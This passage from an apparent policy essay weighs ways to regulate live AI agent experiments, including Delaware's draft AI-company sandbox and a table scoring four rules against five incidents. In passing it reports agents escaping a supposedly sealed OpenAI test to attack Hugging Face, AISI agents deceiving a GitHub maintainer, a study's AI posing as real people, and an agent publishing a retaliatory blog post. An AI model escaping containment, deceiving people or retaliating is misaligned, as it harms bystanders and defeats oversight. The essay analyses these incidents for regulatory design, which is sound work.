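Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the largest AI developers as organizations. Their sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion, a figure they offer only as an illustration, on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American firms work at the frontier.

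Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker can seldom make it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. A bank can quickly turn a safe product into a risky one by managing it badly, so regulators watch the whole bank. They think AI is more like banking, because its safety depends on how a company monitors its models, guards its secrets and vets its staff. The events at OpenAI support their view, because mishandling early warnings and leaving a monitoring system off were failures of the organization as much as of the model.

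A spending threshold would apply equally to a company, a university or a very rich hobbyist, so it isn't a type rule, though it can sound like one. Most type rules would give established institutions permission that others can't get, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan would give the biggest developers extra duties and leave everyone else alone. They do not say what those duties should be.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would not cover live experiments by anyone below its threshold. The University of Zurich and the person behind the matplotlib agent were far below it, and Andon Labs presumably is too. AISI would probably not be covered either, because it tests other organizations' models. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not intend their rules to be the only ones for AI, and they are mainly concerned with dangers from the most advanced systems. Their proposal could make OpenAI's tests safer, but it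 could not serve as a permit system for experiments in general.

### Delaware's companies run by AI

Another option is to admit experiments individually to a supervised test scheme, or sandbox. The EU is setting up sandboxes for AI in general. Delaware, the legal home of more than two million companies, has drafted one specifically for businesses that an AI agent manages.

The draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of firm, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC would have a single owner, and an agent would run it without routine human supervision. The company could do any lawful business except banking. Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature by November 19.

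An applicant would describe the business, its risks to customers and other people, and how it would shut the agent down in an emergency. It would list the Delaware rules it wanted to be exempt from, though the agency responsible for each rule could refuse. It would also have to prove that it had enough capital. A committee that includes the attorney general and the chief justice of the state's Supreme Court would normally decide within 30 days, and could extend that once by up to 30 days. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the state could stop it immediately if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

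The scheme slightly restricts the type of applicant, because applicants must be organizations formed in Delaware. A student could not apply under her own name, but she could form a company there and apply through it.

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for giving agents a legal identity so that victims have someone to hold responsible. John Nay runs the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. The draft supports their argument in one respect, because it would presume that an agent intended whatever it did, and that the agent and its company knew whatever the agent could work out. A victim would therefore not face LASST's problem of proving what the staff knew, at least when suing the AIC.

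But the owner would generally not have to pay the AIC's debts. The draft makes exceptions for fraud, willful lawbreaking and business outside the AIC's stated purpose. If an AIC held $100,000 and its agent did $1 million of damage to a supplier, the supplier might never recover the other $900,000. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection for owners is the incentive to join. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called it excessively generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, has asked Delaware for its safety assessments and warned that Congress might restrict such schemes.

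The protection may be weaker than either side assumes. The draft also requires the owner to keep adding enough money for the AIC's assets to exceed its debts, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Taken literally, that duty could make the owner cover the missing $900,000. The legislature would need to settle this before anyone could tell whether the scheme protects victims or owners.

The scheme would do less for bystanders than for customers. Before dealing with an AIC, a customer would learn who owns it, that the test is temporary and where to complain. The committee would also have to be satisfied that customers would be safe if the test failed. Other people would get no notice, and the public could not read the application. A rejected applicant could not appeal. The draft defines a customer as an organization, so an AIC might not be allowed to sell to individuals. However, the draft's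 references to consumer protection suggest that this is a drafting mistake.

Delaware also has a financial interest in approving AICs. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to Delaware.

### Five experiments under four rules

The table below applies four of the rules to experiments from 2025 and 2026. The type rule admits universities, government bodies and AI companies, but not private individuals. The activity rule uses the three tiers. The duty rule requires a named sponsor with insurance or a bond, and a person who watches the agent and can stop it. The table assumes operators obey the rules, so "never seen" means an operator who obeyed them would have had no reason to apply.

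| Experiment | Type rule | Activity rule | Duty rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | Allowed, because AISI is a government body | Changed, because a tier 3 check would have questioned the open internet connection | Changed, because somebody would have had to watch the agents from the first day | Changed, because AISI could have connected its agents only to sites that agreed |
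| OpenAI's July 2026 run | Never seen, because OpenAI thought the test was sealed | Changed, because agents with hacking skills and no filters need an outside check even in a sealed test | Never seen, because OpenAI did not think it was running a live experiment | Never seen, because OpenAI did not expect to touch anyone's system |
| The Zurich study | Allowed, because the researchers worked at a university | Refused, because the AI posed as real people | Allowed, if someone signed as sponsor | Refused, because the forum banned AI comments |
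| The matplotlib agent | Refused, because the operator was apparently a private individual | Changed, because an agent free to approach any project belongs in tier 2 | Changed, because the operator would have had to give a name and watch the agent | Refused, because the project accepts code only from people |
| Project Vend, first round | Allowed, because Anthropic is an AI company | Allowed, because it belongs in tier 1 | Allowed, because Anthropic could act as sponsor and pay for damage | Allowed, because the shop was in Anthropic's own office |

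The type rule does badly on these cases. It would have blocked only the matplotlib agent, which did less harm than the agents at OpenAI. A stricter version that barred companies would have blocked Project Vend, the most harmless of the five, and still not have covered OpenAI's run. The activity rule looks best, but the comparison favors it unfairly, because anyone who draws up tiers after the incidents knows what to look for. Tiers written in 2024 might well have left out hacking tests in sealed environments.

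### Where the answers are uncertain

An outside check might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents reportedly escaped through a flaw nobody knew about, so an inspector could have looked at the same network and passed it. But an inspector who asked about recent problems should have heard about the forbidden internet access that staff saw in May. That would have been a good reason to refuse approval until OpenAI explained it.

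Three of the rules might or might not have stopped the Zurich study. If the researchers were acting on their own initiative and not for the university, an official applying the type rule should have refused them. The duty rule would have required someone to sign as sponsor, and the researchers, who asked the forum's moderators to keep their names secret, might have dropped the project instead. If they had gone ahead, the bond would have been of little use, because it is hard to put a price on being deceived by an invented trauma counselor. The outcome under the consent rule depends on who counts as the owner. The moderators would have refused, but the system belongs to Reddit, which could in principle have agreed without asking them. Reddit's angry reaction suggests it would have refused too.

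AISI's agents might have reached the same people even with the owners' consent. AISI wanted them to be able to download hacking tools, many of which are hosted on GitHub. If GitHub had agreed to downloads, the agents would still have had access to the site where they deceived a maintainer. An owner's permission would therefore have to distinguish between reading and posting, and the operator would have to enforce that distinction with software.

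The matplotlib case depends most on the assumption that operators obey. The agent's operator was anonymous and could have ignored any regulator, in which case the outcomes "refused" and "changed" would both become "never seen". The consent rule does better than the others here because Scott Shambaugh could enforce it himself by rejecting the code. But it would not have protected him from the blog post the agent wrote in response, because the agent needed nobody's permission to publish it.

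### Combining the rules

An activity rule and a duty rule could easily be combined. Every operator above tier 1 would name a sponsor and hold insurance or a bond large enough to cover the likely damage, and only tier 3 would need approval. This would address the Zurich study, which a duty rule alone would have allowed, and would leave someone responsible if a check failed.

Tiers would also make the work manageable. If only 5% of 9,600 experiments and product launches belonged in tier 3, a regulator able to assess 1,000 applications a year would have 480 to assess and could spend about twice as long on each. A committee like Delaware's, with its chief justice and attorney general, could not handle 480, though it might suit a few unusual cases.

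Consent works better in this combination as an opt-out, so that operators don't have to ask every owner. Agents in the first two tiers would have to stay away from any site or project that posts a machine-readable notice refusing them. Matplotlib and the Reddit forum could each post one. Operators of tier 3 agents would have to ask first, because a notice is a poor defense against an agent that can break in.

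The largest developers could have an additional duty to monitor all tests of powerful agents, including those they believe are sealed. This follows Ball and Ramakrishnan's point that safety depends on how the whole company works. Suppose an outside check misses half of all dangerous leaks, and live monitoring fails to stop one in five of the leaks the check missed. If the two fail independently, 10% of the leaks would reach outsiders. In practice they would often fail together, because an inspector and a monitoring team may both trust the same wrong diagram of the network. OpenAI's response to its June alarm suggests that whoever monitors a test would need the authority to stop it without asking the team running it.

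The combination would burden a careful student more than a rule based on organization type that admitted universities without conditions. For her experiment on 200 software projects, she would have to register, buy a bond and check for notices, though she would not have to wait for approval. An anonymous operator with a downloaded model would bear none of this burden, because he would ignore the requirements.
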